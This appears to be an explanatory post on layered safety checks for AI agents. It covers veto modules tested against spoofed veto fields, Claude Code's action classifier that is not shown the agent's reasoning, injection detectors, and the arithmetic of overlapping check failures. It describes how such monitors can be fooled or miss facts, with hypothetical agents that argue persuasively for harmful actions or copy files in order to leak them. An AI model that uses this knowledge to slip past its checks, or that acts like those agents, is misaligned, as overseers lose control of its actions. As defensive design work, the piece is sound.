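A veto module is useless if it doesn't affect what the agent does, so Jia compared a complete agent with a version that had no veto component. In each trial, the experimenter chose in advance which of six possible answers was correct. The veto score was the share of correct answers when information about a veto should have determined the answer, minus the share of unnecessary changes of answer when only an irrelevant detail changed.

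The complete agent outscored the version without the component in all seven sets of tests, which together had 57,816 scored responses. The smallest difference was 0.992, on a scale where a perfect agent scores 1 and an agent that never responds to veto information scores 0. The component was therefore responsible for almost all of the agent's vetoing in this task.

But an agent that follows its veto information isn't necessarily exercising judgment. In a related experiment, Jia gave two models only the field that should decide the response. Both were right every time, but the test was easy because the field contained the code for the correct action. When Jia replaced the field with one from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed the wrong field 96% of the time and Qwen3-max followed it 53% of the time.

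Anyone who can write to the veto field can therefore often control the veto. Jia added a small program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event and deferred the decision if it didn't. This reduced the share of wrong fields that each model followed to about 3%. For the customer database, a "backup exists" field would be safe to rely on only if the backup system had written it. If the agent fills in the field itself, a mistaken belief about the backup will affect both its proposal and its veto.

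### Hiding the agent's reasoning from the checker

Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the agent's own text or tool results. An agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by stating that a file definitely belongs to it. Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge the agent's actions without access to its arguments for them.

Tests on overeager actions supported this choice. The classifier performed worse when it also received the agent's text and tool results, possibly because longer records are harder to read and give the agent's view of events more influence. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages.

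Withholding tool results from the classifier also helps against planted instructions. A separate detector scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. An attacker has to get past this detector, steer the agent into a harmful action and get that action past the classifier, which isn't shown the planted text. Anthropic reasonably expects this to be much harder than getting past either check alone, but it published no figures on how often the two fail together.

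This protection also hides facts from the classifier. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up. If the agent has searched for backups of the customer database and found none, the classifier doesn't see that either. A good solution is to have the harness look up important facts and pass them directly to the classifier, as Claude Code's harness now does with unsaved changes in a code repository.

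Hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier also removes evidence of bad intentions. An agent might write that it is copying a file to leak it later, even though the copy command itself looks harmless. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement to the classifier. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch this agent, while the classifier could catch one that hides its intentions but takes an obviously dangerous action. The two checks use different evidence, so their errors should overlap less.

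A checker that sees different evidence from the agent can still make some of the same errors. When auto mode was new, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a Claude agent and its checker shared much of their training. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had agreed to, a mistake an agent could easily make too.

### Adding more layers

More layers help only while they catch new cases. Suppose that for 5% of dangerous actions, the decisive fact is missing from everything the checks receive, such as the fact that a folder has no backup. All the checks miss these actions. If each check misses 10% of dangerous actions overall, and its other errors are independent, then n checks miss:

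0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526^n

One check misses 10%, two miss 5.3% and three miss 5.01%. More checks can't bring the miss rate below 5%, but each can add false alarms. If every check independently blocks 1% of harmless actions, three will block about 3% and ten almost 10%. Looking up whether a backup exists could improve safety more than adding seven checks without that information.

These figures assume that any layer can block an action by itself, unlike the two stages of Claude Code's classifier.

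Developers can measure how much two checks' misses overlap by running both on the same 1,000 dangerous actions. If each check misses 100 and the misses are independent, both should miss the same action about 10 times. If they miss the same 60 actions, the second check adds much less protection than its own miss rate suggests. Small test sets can't measure this overlap reliably. On Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions, two independent checks that each missed nine should share only one or two misses. Developers should also repeat the measurement with deliberate attacks, because checks that miss different accidents may still share a weakness to persuasive text.

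A rule-based gate is often a better second layer than another language model because no text can persuade it, although it may still rely on false information. "Add more layers" is *metaphor only* as a lesson from the brain. Engineers used layered defences long before AI agents existed, and the brain's layers share too many inputs and parts to be a good model of independence.

### Letting the agent veto itself

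Self-checking, as in *Think Before You Act*, takes little extra work and can prevent some dangerous proposals. Some models in Cartagena and Teixeira's test were much more careful under some instructions than under others. But self-checking only works if the agent's judgment influences its action, and the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Järviniemi and colleagues show that it often doesn't. The agent may also repeat the mistake that led to the proposal when it decides whether to veto it. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the customer database has a backup will see no reason to veto deleting it.

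"Let the agent veto itself" is also *metaphor only*. Neuroscientists haven't shown that awareness gives people a separate power to veto their actions, and even if they had, engineers would still have to work out how to connect a model's judgment to its tool calls. The harness can make that connection from outside the agent. It can question a model in a separate call, giving it facts the harness has looked up but not the agent's arguments, and refuse the action if the answer is "block". That model's judgment then decides whether the command runs, even if the model is another copy of the agent.
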